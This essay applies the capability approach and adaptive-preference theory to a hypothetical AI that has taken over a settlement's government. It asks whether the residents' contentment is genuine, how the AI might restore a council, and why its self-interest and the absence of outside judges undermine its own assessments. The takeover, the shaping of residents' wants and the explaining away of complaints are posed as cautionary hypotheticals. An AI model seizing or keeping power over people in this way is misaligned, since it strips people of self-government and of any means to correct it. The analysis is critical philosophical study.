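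But her demand for independent evidence applies to them. The AI cannot assume that powerlessness is bad for people and conclude that contented residents must be mistaken, because those residents are among the few who could say whether it is bad. It could learn more by asking about their activities than about their mood. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry notes that disabled people often explain how they achieve familiar goods in unusual ways. It quotes Connie Panzarino, who was mostly paralysed and could eat only puréed food. She ran her own therapy practice, served on several boards, and took her blender out to dinner with friends.

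A resident might similarly describe an unusual way of governing her own life. Perhaps residents meet before filling in the yearly forms, agree on what to ask for, and have several times got the AI to drop a plan it preferred. That would be a kind of political participation, and an outsider who noticed only that there was no council would have mistaken an unusual arrangement for deprivation. But if the residents could tell the AI only that the gardens were lovely, it would know that they were enjoying themselves but have no sign that they had any control.

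### Lists that people write for themselves

Nussbaum's critics often say that the people whose lives a standard covers should write it. Development workers have sometimes done this by asking poor people what a good life requires and building the standard from their answers. This corrects many of an outsider's mistakes. Blind people, for example, don't need to be persuaded to leave sight off a list of necessities.

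Adaptation can distort this method too, because people may not list things they have stopped missing. Before the government programme, the women Nussbaum met in Andhra Pradesh might have written a sincere list that left out electricity and teachers.

A lot may depend on whose answers a benefactor includes. Suppose the settlement has 2,000 adults, 500 of whom lived under the council, and the AI asks all of them whether any decent life requires a say in government. Of the 500 older residents, 300 say yes, compared with 150 of the 1,500 younger ones.

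| Whose answers count | Yes | No | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 450 | 1,550 | 22.5% |
| Only people who lived under the council | 300 | 200 | 60% |
| Everyone except people who reject a say without having had one | 450 | 200 | 69% |

The last row is close to Begon's proposal, which excludes people only when they reject an opportunity they never had. This rule produces the most support because it counts the 150 younger residents who want a say in government without having tried it and excludes the 1,350 who don't want one. Once the older residents died, support would be 100%, since only the younger supporters would count. The same rule could put almost any untried thing on the list. Begon prevents this by protecting only capabilities that people widely consider essential, but in an isolated settlement most people no longer consider a say essential. The rule works much better if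 people from other towns can also take part.

The wording of the question matters too. The old campaigner doesn't want her seat back, but she might still think that a child born today should be able to stand for one. People who have given up hope for themselves may find it easier to say what a stranger or a grandchild should have. The AI could ask residents to list what they would want for a new settlement across the valley, then compare that list with their own yearly requests. A large difference would give it a reason, in the residents' own terms, to look further. It would learn less from the twenty-year-old, who might recommend only gardens for the new settlement.

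### Public reasoning

Sen has always refused to publish a fixed list like Nussbaum's. He thinks people should decide which capabilities matter by scrutinizing their reasons together in public, and that a theorist should not settle the answer beforehand. Public discussion improves on a survey because people have to explain their answers to one another. A resident who said a council would be a waste of time might have to hear from the man who sat on it for nine years, or from a neighbour who had lost a dispute with the AI and had nowhere to appeal.

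Jansson (2016), in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, doubts that such a procedure can avoid perfectionist assumptions, as Sen wants it to. One reason to share this doubt is that anyone who insists that people reach their values through shared and critical discussion already seems to favor that way of living, which puts a person who would rather follow tradition or a trusted leader at a disadvantage.

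To find out by public reasoning whether the settlement's people need a say in how they live, the AI would have to call them together, let them argue, and accept what they decided. That would already give them much of what the old council gave them. If the AI ignored the result, it would only be holding a more elaborate survey. This bias toward participation may not be a serious fault, because residents who found the assembly tedious could vote to stop meeting. They would then be rejecting something they had experienced, although those who missed it would need some way to call the next meeting.

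### Negotiated norms for AI systems

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues apply a related idea to AI in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that preferences change too much with time and context to guide an AI with a wide range of tasks. In their view, an AI should instead follow standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on those standards. They would rather have many AI systems following different standards than one powerful system serving the combined preferences of humanity.

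The standards of a role can answer many questions about how to treat people without a theory of flourishing. People who disagree about religion, ambition and the value of politics can still agree that a judge should hear both sides and give reasons, or that a teacher should prepare pupils to manage without her. In the settlement, the AI is both judge and teacher, and has many other roles. If it taught by the ordinary standard for teachers, it would show the twenty-year-old's younger brother how to run a meeting and read a budget, whether or not he had asked, and it could do so without claiming that a life without these activities is less than human.

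A standard for the AI's biggest job, ruling the settlers, would be much harder to agree on, because nobody gave it that job. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want agreements that benefit people on all sides and limit harm, but people negotiate badly when they can't walk away. The settlers can't, because they depend on the AI for food and medicine, while it needs nothing from them. Settlers who had adapted would also ask for too little. They might give up an appeals court in exchange for a bandstand and be satisfied with the deal.

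They would probably have struck a better bargain before the AI took over, when they still had a council and could grow their own food. The AI could hold itself to the terms they would have demanded then, or adopt the terms that a self-governing town had negotiated with its own AI systems. Either way, the AI would not be setting the standard itself. But the twenty-year-old would be living under terms chosen by her grandparents or by strangers, and she might reasonably ask when she could negotiate her own.

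## Would it be enough to restore people's options and leave their wants alone?

The AI could answer the twenty-year-old by reopening the council tomorrow and leaving her free to ignore it. She would keep her roses, and nobody would tell her she ought to want a vote. This follows the capability approach's main reply to the charge of paternalism, which is that a benefactor should secure a capability and let each person decide whether to exercise it.

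Nussbaum makes this reply herself, but she says it avoids the problem only "to some extent". She values choices that involve examining one's life critically, and she admits that many people don't use their reason that way. A resident who gardens because her mother did has made a choice in the everyday sense, but perhaps not in Nussbaum's.

Claassen (2014), in *Capability Paternalism*, finds another limit. He draws on exceptions that Nussbaum allows to derive five kinds of case in which a capability theory more or less has to promote functionings themselves. He warns that some of these kinds could grow to cover more cases. In the settlement, for instance, a council would need people who can read a budget, so the school might have to make sure children learn how, whether or not they want to.

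### A model of what people can reach

Alex John London and Hoda Heidari, of Carnegie Mellon University, have turned the capability approach into a mathematical model for judging what AI systems do to people. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, start with a possible life, *b*, which lists what a person would be and do. The lives she can reach depend on her resources (*x*), her own characteristics, such as strength and skills (*c*), the conditions of her society, such as its roads and social norms (*s*), and the way she uses what she has (*f*):

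*b = f(x; s, c)*

At any given moment she can choose *f* and, within limits, *x*, but she can't choose *c* or *s*. The rest of the model uses five more symbols:

- *Q* is the set of all the lives she can reach.
- *r(b)* scores a life by how much access it gives her to each basic capability. London and Heidari use Nussbaum's list for these.
- *θ* is the minimum acceptable score for each basic capability.
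- *Q∗* is the set of lives in *Q* that meet every minimum, so that *r(b) ≥ θ*.
- *v(b)* scores a life by how well it serves each of her own considered goals.

London and Heidari hold that everyone is entitled to a non-empty *Q∗*, meaning at least one available life that meets every minimum. If someone has that option but prefers a life that falls below a minimum, others should generally respect her choice.

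Their main condition on what an AI may do to someone follows from this entitlement. If her *Q∗* contains a life before the AI acts, it must still contain one afterwards:

*if Q∗ ≠ ∅ before, then Q∗ ≠ ∅ after*

The symbol ∅ stands for the empty set. The AI may remove some good options, but never the last life that meets every minimum.

A second condition protects her own goals. It concerns the best lives she can reach, those where no other reachable life would serve one of her goals better without serving another worse. For each of these lives, the AI must leave her able to reach a life that serves every one of her goals at least as well.

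### Four possible lives

Suppose the twenty-year-old cares about roses and friends, and that health and a say in government are the only basic capabilities that matter. The minimum score for each capability is 5, and the scores are invented.

| Life | Health | Say in government | Roses | Friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardener | 9 | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| Violinist | 9 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Councillor who gardens at weekends | 8 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
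| Hermit in the hills, outside the AI's rule | 2 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

Under the AI's rule she can reach every life except the councillor's, and her *Q∗* is empty. As a gardener or violinist she would be healthy but have no say. As a hermit she would govern herself, but her health would suffer. She can meet either minimum on its own, but in the model she is entitled to a life that meets both.

If the AI reopens the council, the councillor's life enters her *Q∗*. She will still choose roses or the violin, because the councillor's life serves both her goals less well than the gardener's life does. Her choice meets the model's only requirement, that she could have chosen otherwise.

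Now suppose a resident with the same goals lived there before the takeover, when all four lives were available. By closing the council, the AI removed the only life in her *Q∗*, which the main condition forbids. The second condition would have allowed this, because she lost no life she would have chosen. The main condition can therefore detect a loss that nobody minds, which Christiano's consultation test could not.

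### Changing values and empty sets

The model has two gaps that matter for adaptive preferences, and London and Heidari acknowledge both. They treat *v* as fixed and leave changes in people's values to later work. But the old campaigner's values changed. She prized her seat when the AI took power, so closing the council violated both the main condition and the second. By her present values, it violated only the main one. The model doesn't specify whether to use her earlier values or her present ones.

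London and Heidari do separate considered values from passing preferences. In one of their examples, a man installs software to stop himself sending messages when he is drunk, because when he is sober he doesn't want them sent. The distinction doesn't help with the campaigner, who is sober and well informed and has been indifferent to politics for years.

The other gap is that the main condition covers only people who start with something in their *Q∗*. The twenty-year-old's has always been empty. In a footnote, London and Heidari say that the minimal obligation to someone like her is not to impede her access to basic capabilities any further. The AI can meet that obligation without changing anything it does. So the main condition forbids taking the council away but doesn't require restoring it, and the condition will cover fewer and fewer people as the older residents die.

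Their formula for improving someone's real freedom has a related problem. It requires some life in the new *Q∗* to be better than some life in the old one, which is impossible if the old set is empty. Read literally, it implies that reopening the council would not be an improvement for her. London and Heidari can't have intended this, because they say that the most significant benefits lift people above a minimum they could not previously reach.

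One could repair the model by requiring a benefactor to put a life into someone's empty *Q∗* whenever it can. This fits London and Heidari's view that everyone is entitled to such a life, and it would cover the settlement that lost its government to an epidemic. But it would turn a rule against harming people into a duty to help them, and London and Heidari leave open who has a claim to that help.

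### Options that nobody uses

Suppose the AI accepts this duty and reopens the council, and only three people stand for the nine seats. Robeyns explains that even when an option is real, someone with adaptive preferences may not believe it is open to her, or may think she should not use it. A benefactor who assumes that her preferences have not adapted will then mistake her inaction for a free choice that it ought to respect. Burchardt found that sixteen-year-olds' decisions about staying in education depended heavily on past deprivation, which suggests that this is a practical worry.

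The AI may also have restored fewer options than it thinks. Ratti and Graves point out that a law keeping girls in school until eighteen may achieve little in neighbourhoods that disapprove of it. In the settlement, if nobody under thirty can chair a meeting, or if people think it ungrateful to stand for election, unlocking the council chamber adds nothing to most residents' *Q*. They would have what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* calls a merely formal right.

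London and Heidari, following Aristotle, note that people develop many skills by practising them. Residents would therefore need to learn to govern partly by doing it, perhaps starting with the school or the park, and the AI would have to accept some clumsy decisions. Practice would probably change what some of them wanted, so the AI could not leave their wants entirely alone, but it could teach a woman to chair a meeting without telling her that she should enjoy it.

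Some residents would stay at home even then, but the option could still protect them, for a reason Pettit (2001) gives in *Capability and Freedom*. He argues that people can be free without making every choice themselves, provided that what happens depends on their preferences and doesn't match them only by luck. Sen's example is the police, who protect his liberty by preventing street crime while he does nothing. Pettit was defending Sen against the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who had complained that Sen's idea of a good life was too "athletic" because it seemed to require constant choosing and striving.

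Pettit thinks idle citizens can control a government in a similar way. Officials may fear how they would react, activists may speak for them, or officials may have to live under their own laws. This kind of control works less well for people who have adapted so thoroughly that they would accept anything, since nobody needs to fear their reaction. They would have to rely on the few neighbours who still want a vote.

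An open council also lets people's wants change without anyone pushing them. The twenty-year-old might go to one meeting because a friend is speaking, and find that she has views about the school. The AI doesn't have to decide beforehand that her indifference is a defect. If she never goes, her indifference will be better evidence of what she wants than it was when there was no meeting to attend.

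### Which options count

The AI has restored a council rather than, for example, a casino, so it has already judged that some options matter more than others. The result in the table depends heavily on requiring a score of at least 5 for a say in government. If the minimum were 0, the gardener's life would have been in everyone's *Q∗* all along, and the main condition would have allowed the takeover.

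London and Heidari let the minimum vary with a person's characteristics, but not with her resources or her society. The AI therefore couldn't lower it by pointing out what the residents had grown used to. It might argue that people who have forgotten how to govern are owed less, since skills are among a person's characteristics. But that would misuse the model, which varies the minimum to allow for disabilities so profound that someone could never reach the usual level.

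Carter (2014) argues in *Is the Capability Approach Paternalist?* that the approach can lose all traces of paternalism only if it also values freedom independently of what the options are. But an AI that valued options only in this way would have trouble explaining why a council matters more than a voice-controlled speaker, which London and Heidari cite as a benefit that is trivial for many users. It could say that a council lets people create options nobody has thought of yet. This is a good reason to value a council, though those future options would be hard to measure.

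A more practical reply is that restoring the wrong options does less damage when nobody has to use them. If the AI reopens a council that people turn out not to need, it wastes some resources, which might matter to a pseudokind AI but needn't matter to the residents. But the residents stay unprotected if the AI wrongly decides that they don't need a council.

That reply works better for libraries than for governments, because people who use political power also govern those who don't. Suppose the new council diverts water from the rose beds to an orchard, and the gardener's score for roses falls from 9 to 7. The twenty-year-old can no longer reach any life that serves both her goals as well as her old one did. If the AI could foresee this, the second condition would forbid it to reopen the council. Everyone else would then have no vote because of a want she formed under the AI's rule.

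London and Heidari can answer this. They say people may claim the freedom to pursue their life plans only as long as they don't impinge on others' basic entitlements. So the gardener has no claim to a water supply that depends on her neighbours having no say in how to share it. But their formula for the second condition omits this qualification, and would need to include it before an AI could safely apply the formula here.

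### An offer the AI would honour

Suppose the council votes to have human doctors run the clinic, and the AI thinks this is a mistake. If the AI overrules the vote, the council never had the power to govern.

Pettit sets two requirements for a person's preference to be decisive. What happens must follow her preference whatever she prefers, since, as Berlin argued, nobody becomes free by giving up a wish. Her getting what she prefers must also not depend on the favour of someone more powerful. Pettit imagines an oil-rich ruler who gives his poor subjects food, excellent teachers and flights to the best hospitals abroad, and lets them refuse any of it. Like a Roman slave with a kind master, they are treated well only as long as the ruler chooses. Pettit thinks they can expect to function very well but still lack the capability to do so. A council that the AI had promised to obey would meet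 the first requirement but not the second, because it would still depend on the AI's favour.

Sen replied to this view by comparing three situations of a disabled woman, as Qizilbash recounts in *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom*. In the first, nobody helps her and she can't leave her house. In the second, kind volunteers always take her wherever she wants to go. In the third, she has well-paid staff who have to obey her. Pettit's theory treats her as unfree in the first two. Sen objects that she can go out when she has the volunteers, and that a theory of freedom should distinguish this from being stuck at home.

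Sen is right that this difference matters, and a council that lasts only as long as the AI is willing would be much better than none. But the volunteers take her wherever she likes. If they took her only to places they approved of, she wouldn't be able to move around freely, even on Sen's account. Likewise, an AI that carried out only the decisions it agreed with wouldn't have given anyone the capability to govern.

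Even an AI that obeyed every decision would leave people insecure. De-Shalit and Wolff (2013) argue in *On Fertile Functionings* that people need their functionings to be secure, an idea Nussbaum adopted as "capability security". Insecurity can also affect what people ask for. In a variation on Pettit's example, the subjects keep their benefits by flattering the ruler and his family. Qizilbash discusses Nora, from Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, whose husband lets her do nearly anything she likes. When she leaves him, she says she had come to share his tastes, or pretended to. Councillors whom the AI could dismiss at will might similarly vote for whatever they expected it to accept.

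The AI can reduce this insecurity, though it can't remove it with a promise. Pettit allows that independence from someone's favour comes in degrees, depending on how hard it would be for them to impose their will. The AI could hand over, one at a time, things it could not easily take back, such as the waterworks. With each transfer, the council would depend less on the AI's goodwill.

The residents might then vote to close the council and hand everything back to the AI. Claassen lists people's responsibility for choices that take away their own capabilities among the issues that decide how paternalistic a capability theory becomes. If the AI refused, it would be overruling the residents again. If it took power back permanently, everyone born afterwards would start with an empty *Q∗*. It could instead do the daily work of governing for as long as the residents liked, while leaving the waterworks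 under human control and letting any later group of residents reopen the council. The twenty-year-old could then go back to her roses without taking away her daughter's chance to stand for election.

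## Can an AI that rules people judge whether they have adapted to its rule?

If the residents voted to close the reopened council, they might have given self-government a fair try and disliked it, or they might have adapted so thoroughly to the AI's rule that no other government could suit them. In the settlement, the AI would decide which of these is true, and by doing so it would also decide who governs.

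Philosophers who write about adaptive preferences usually imagine a benefactor weaker than an AI that rules people, such as an aid worker or a government department, and much of their advice depends on the benefactor having limited power.

### How ruling differs from helping

An AI that judges whether people have adapted to its rule is investigating a loss it caused. An aid worker who visits a village without clean water, by contrast, usually had no part in causing the shortage, and if she decides that the villagers have learned to expect too little, she has more work to do. If the AI decides that the residents have adapted, it has to admit that it harmed them and probably give up power, so it has an incentive to find them content. The incentive reverses when they refuse one of its plans, because the AI can then get its way by blaming the refusal on adaptation. An AI could sincerely care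 about people and still favour whichever conclusion suited it at the time.

Aid agencies have interests too. Khader objects that microcredit projects, which make small loans to poor women, bring in an income but leave the women open to exploitation by husbands and multinational corporations. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, her complaint is that by calling this empowerment, development organizations can justify strategies that serve rich countries. But a village can turn down a loan, a journalist can report the exploitation, and another charity can offer something better, while the settlers have no other benefactor and nowhere else to live except the hills.

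The AI also has far more influence than an aid worker over the wants it asks about. An aid worker might spend a few hours a week in a village where people learn what to want mostly from one another. The AI chooses what the school teaches, which jobs exist and which examples appear on the yearly form. Unlike the AIs in the formal models, it can have this influence without trying to make people's wants easier to satisfy. For example, a form that gives "a new bandstand" as its sample request already suggests what sort of thing to ask for.

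### People who have known nothing else

When a human ruler dies, the heir may be weaker, and the subjects get a chance to reconsider how they are ruled. An AI may never need an heir, so eventually everyone alive could have grown up under its rule.

The sixteenth-century French jurist Étienne de La Boétie writes in *The Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* that people born under a tyranny obey willingly and take their condition for granted, though their parents submitted because they had to. He compares them to people born during a six-month night, who would not long for the sun unless someone told them about it.

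La Boétie thought that a few people would always resist, and would invent liberty even if it had vanished from the earth. This is more a hope than a finding. His own description suggests that such people need material to learn from, because they study and recall the past to judge the present. He remarks that even a careless heir sometimes looks through his father's accounts to check whether anyone has cheated him. The settlement's closest equivalent to those accounts is the old council's minutes, which are in the archive that the AI looks after.

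A kind AI could also lose these people without meaning to. Suppose a restless fifteen-year-old is always organizing her classmates. The AI notices and offers to let her run the youth orchestra. She is delighted and spends the next forty years running it. Nobody has silenced her, but the settlement has lost the person most likely to start a council.

### What an AI might do better

An AI would have advantages over an aid worker. It could compare what the old campaigner says now with letters she wrote before the takeover, and follow her granddaughter from birth to old age. Aid programmes usually have to show results within a few years, but an AI could let a council run for fifteen before drawing conclusions. If it ruled a hundred settlements, it could restore the council in twenty chosen at random and compare them with the rest. That would be better evidence about adaptation to lost power than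 anyone has now.

An AI might also be less parochial than people are. In *Transnational Feminisms, Nonideal Theory, and “Other” Women’s Power*, Khader (2017) warns that people mistake the customs they know for the ideals behind them. In her example, someone from a place where most people eat rice might demand a right to rice, when the ideal is adequate nutrition. An AI that knew how thousands of communities have governed themselves might look for a form of control that suited the residents, rather than insist on a nine-member council with a chamber. But it may have learned its idea of good government from books that make the same mistake.

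More information helps the AI only if it distinguishes residents who have adapted from those who never cared about politics. Suppose 95% of each group would say they are content. Hearing a resident say so would leave the AI as unsure as before about which group that resident belongs to. Fear can also distort answers. Enslaved people in the American South learned to tell strangers that they were content, because some owners sent spies to ask. The AI treats the residents more gently than those owners did, but if it can hear every conversation, it can't easily tell whether they are content or just being careful.

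No one else could check the AI's conclusion either. If it announced after fifteen years that the twenty self-governing settlements were no happier, people in the other eighty would have no evidence except the AI's own report.

### Ratifying a loss and overriding a refusal

If the AI mistakes an adapted want for a genuine one, it approves a loss, as when it treats the old campaigner's indifference as consent and turns the council chamber into a greenhouse. The opposite mistake may lead it to override a genuine refusal. The man who hated his nine years on the council says he never wants to attend another meeting. An AI that blamed its own rule for his dislike might make him attend for his own good, and treat each complaint as further evidence that he needed it.

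In any one year, the man probably suffers more than the campaigner. He loses his evenings and has to listen to a ruler telling him that he doesn't know his own mind. But the total harm also depends on how long a mistake lasts, as these invented figures show.

| Mistake | Harm per year | Years until someone corrects it | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratifying a loss | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Overriding a refusal, where complaints stop the AI | 4 | 2 | 8 |
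| Overriding a refusal, where the AI explains complaints away | 4 | 50 | 200 |

Overriding people does the least harm here if their complaints can stop it, and by far the most if they can't. An aid agency that misjudges a village often finds out quickly, because people stop turning up. An AI that ruled people would hear their complaints too, but nothing would force it to act on them.

Few people would object to a ratified loss of self-government, since most of those it harms no longer mind it. The loss also becomes harder to undo as the people who know how to run a meeting grow old, whereas the AI could close an unwanted council in an afternoon.

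Overriding a refusal is much harder to reverse if the AI does it by changing what people want. Suppose it filled the school day with politics until the children longed to hold political office. If that proved to be a mistake, the AI could correct it only by changing their desires again, and nobody would know what they would have wanted without its influence.

### Rulers who claimed to know better

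Colonial governments often discounted what their subjects said they wanted, and some of their officials sincerely meant well. Evelyn Baring (Lord Cromer), who ran Egypt for Britain until 1907, wrote in *Political and Literary Essays, 1908-1913* (1913) that a ruler should ask what was best for the subject race, not what would profit England. He thought the ruler need not always "inquire too closely" into what the people themselves thought best, though their opinion deserved serious consideration. The colonial governor Frederick Lugard similarly described the ruling power as a trustee for African peoples who were "not yet able to stand alone".

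After Baring's death, The Spectator's *Lord Cromer* (1917) praised him for governing Egyptians by what they would desire "if they were better judges". That standard is uncomfortably close to the modern proposal that an AI should follow people's informed or extrapolated wants. The magazine compared Egyptians to a child who prefers jam and pastry to regular meals, and believed that Eastern peoples preferred arbitrary personal rule to just and efficient government. So it expected Egyptians to prefer another kind of rule to Britain's, and had already decided that their preference should not count.

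Rulers sometimes know better than the people they rule. In one of the magazine's stories, a sanitary officer ordered a farmer's wife to remove a cesspool that was contaminating her drinking water in a cholera year. She was furious and threatened to appeal to Baring. The officer was right about the water, but that doesn't show who should have governed Egypt. Likewise, even if the settlement's AI were right about every disease, it could still be wrong about the council.

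Rulers also had material reasons to trust their own judgment. The philosopher John Stuart Mill linked Britain's wish to keep its colonies as captive markets to its practice of settling their internal affairs according to its own ideas.

In *Do Muslim Women Really Need Saving?* (2002), the anthropologist Lila Abu-Lughod finds a similar mixture of motives in campaigns to rescue women. She draws on the historian Leila Ahmed's account of Baring's time in Egypt, when the British focused their concern for Egyptian women on the veil but did not support their education. Baring also opposed votes for women in Britain.

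Abu-Lughod was writing during the American war in Afghanistan, which the First Lady, Laura Bush, had defended partly as a fight for women's rights. Pashtun women in one region had worn burqas long before the Taliban, and many people saw the burqa as a way for women to go out in public and remain respectable. Some Americans were surprised that Afghan women kept wearing it after the Taliban lost power. Abu-Lughod expected most Afghan women to choose some other modest covering if nobody forced the burqa on them. She argues that anyone who saves a woman from one situation is also saving her to another, and is presuming that the new one is better.

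She also quotes Christian missionaries who met in Cairo in 1906 and wrote of Muslim women, "They will never cry for themselves". It is hard to see how the women could have refuted this, since a missionary could take either their silence or a defense of their lives as a sign of oppression. An AI that blamed every refusal on adaptation would reason the same way.

In *Minds of Their Own* (2002), the philosopher Uma Narayan describes the Pirzada women, who belong to a Sufi community in India. They complained that the burqa made them faint in the heat and trip into drains, and they called themselves "frogs in a well" because seclusion kept them ignorant of so much. But they valued their standing in the community, and some used the burqa to slip off to the cinema while their husbands thought they were at the bazaar. They were neither prisoners who obeyed only because someone forced them nor dupes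 who accepted everything their culture told them, which is how Narayan thinks outsiders tend to imagine such women.

Narayan says that people often choose a bundle of things, some of which they don't want, because they lack the power to separate them. A settler who votes to keep the AI's rule may be choosing medicine and quiet evenings, which come bundled with having no appeal against its decisions. The AI could offer her the medicine together with a right of appeal and see what she chooses, instead of trying to work out whether she has adapted to the whole arrangement.

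Narayan supports giving women more education, more work and protection from coercion, but she opposes using the state to eliminate practices such as veiling. She asks readers to imagine police chasing women who wear makeup and manhandling them while they scrub their faces. In deciding when the state may use force, she counts a choice as autonomous if a normal adult makes it without serious impairment or outright coercion, even under heavy social pressure.

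The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* replies that thin tests like this overlook the more complex effects of oppression, though they may be acceptable for limiting state interference. Narayan herself suggests that people may see their situation more clearly when oppression is blatant than when it is subtle, and the AI's rule is very subtle. Her test is therefore a poor way to find out what the settlers have lost, but a good way to restrain the AI, which could not override someone's refusal just by claiming to find hidden damage in them.

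### Silence can serve a ruler too

A ruler might prefer that nobody ask whether its subjects have adapted to its rule. La Boétie writes that when the Lydians rebelled in Sardis, their chief city, Cyrus did not want to sack it or keep an army there. He opened brothels, taverns and public games instead, and never had to fight the Lydians again. If it is disrespectful to question the contentment of conquered people, we cannot fault Cyrus for pacifying them this way. Sen writes that inequalities often survive "by making allies out of the deprived", so a lack of protest does not show that nothing is wrong.

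Abu-Lughod doesn't recommend silence either. She thinks it is "too late not to interfere", because powerful outsiders have already shaped the lives in question, and she asks them to examine their own part in other people's hardship. An AI that took her advice would start by examining what it had done to the settlement, rather than what was wrong with the residents. Khader similarly thinks people can criticize rescuers without accepting every practice. She wants outsiders to ask which changes would reduce oppression in present conditions, instead of ranking whole cultures against an ideal they think their own nearly meets.

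The philosopher Bernard Williams proposed a principle that could help here. *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (Aytac 2022) explains that, under this principle, people's acceptance of a ruler's justification does not count if the ruler's own coercive power produced that acceptance. A lack of complaint does not settle the matter either. *The Basic Legitimation Demand* (2013) quotes Williams's remark that "people can be drilled by coercive power into accepting its exercise". The AI never drilled anyone, but Williams also thought a broader idea of coercion, which includes institutions that unintentionally limit people's opportunities, could be plausible. On that broader idea, the principle would cover people who adapted after the council was closed.

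The principle discounts people's acceptance of power, but not their refusals. An AI that followed it could therefore use the suspicion that people had adapted only to question its own power. The suspicion would not excuse forcing people to attend meetings, but the AI could keep the chamber open and continue to owe them a justification.

Aytac thinks the principle rejects too much. People may accept a state because its power over others is part of their identity, even though it has not coerced them into feeling that way. If the residents took pride in how the AI drove off bandits, for instance, the principle might discount their support although nobody had dominated them. This is a serious problem for a theory of state legitimacy, but it matters less for an AI trying not to flatter itself, because discounting people's support only deprives the AI of an argument for staying in power.

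### Safeguards that need someone to enforce them

An AI could adopt Williams's principle and still be the only one applying it. Development workers can protect people from their own misjudgments as workers in several ways, but most of these safeguards work much less well when nobody can make the benefactor comply.

| Safeguard | What it could do if the AI held all the power | What it could not do |
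|---|---|---|
| Deliberation on equal terms | Bring out complaints and trade-offs that the AI had missed | Make the terms equal |
| Protected dissent | Show that some people still mind | Protect them if the AI changed its mind |
| Trial periods | Let people experience an option again | Stop the AI from ending a trial early or calling it a failure |
| Outside judges | Give an independent opinion, if any outsiders remain | Enforce a ruling that the AI rejects |

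Khader's deliberative method works best when villagers can send away an aid worker they don't want. The settlers can't send the AI away, and it could probably out-argue any of them. It would help if the AI let them talk among themselves, but it would still decide what to do about what they said.

If the AI also promised never to punish dissent, and kept its promise, residents could tell it about many of its mistakes. According to The Spectator, Baring encouraged Egyptians to appeal to him, however strange or ill-founded their complaints. Appealing to him might settle a dispute about irrigation, but it was no remedy for complaints about Baring himself.

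A ruler may also hear only the complaints that suit it. Abu-Lughod describes how Americans celebrated the Revolutionary Association of the Women of Afghanistan for exposing the Taliban's abuses. The group also opposed the American bombing from the start, but few people listened. Likewise, the AI might act readily on complaints about the old council's corruption and overlook those about its own rule.

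A trial can mislead if it ends before people have readjusted, but a ruler can also set conditions that nobody could meet. The Spectator (1910) wanted Britain to stay in India and Egypt until its rule was "no longer necessary or useful", but said Britain should not try to educate people there to govern themselves. Indians and Egyptians would have had to become ready for self-government without help from the country judging them. In a fairer trial, the AI would teach people the necessary skills, set the trial's length beforehand, and let the council continue afterwards unless the residents closed it. The AI could still break these rules if nobody could stop it.

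Outside judges could prevent that, but only if they were independent and had some power of their own. Baring thought Parliament could call colonial officials to account for unjust or overbearing conduct. Parliament had that power, but it answered to British voters, not to Egyptians. A copy of the AI might be a similar judge, able to catch the AI's errors but sharing its interest in keeping people under its rule. The settlers would do better with judges from a town that still governed itself, who could talk to them in private and had something the AI needed, such as control of a power station. If the AI ruled every town, there would be no such judges.

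People therefore have to arrange most of these protections while they still have some bargaining power. One of the simplest would be to keep a copy of the council's minutes where the AI could not alter it. Their grandchildren could then find out that people once had a vote, though the copy would not restore it.
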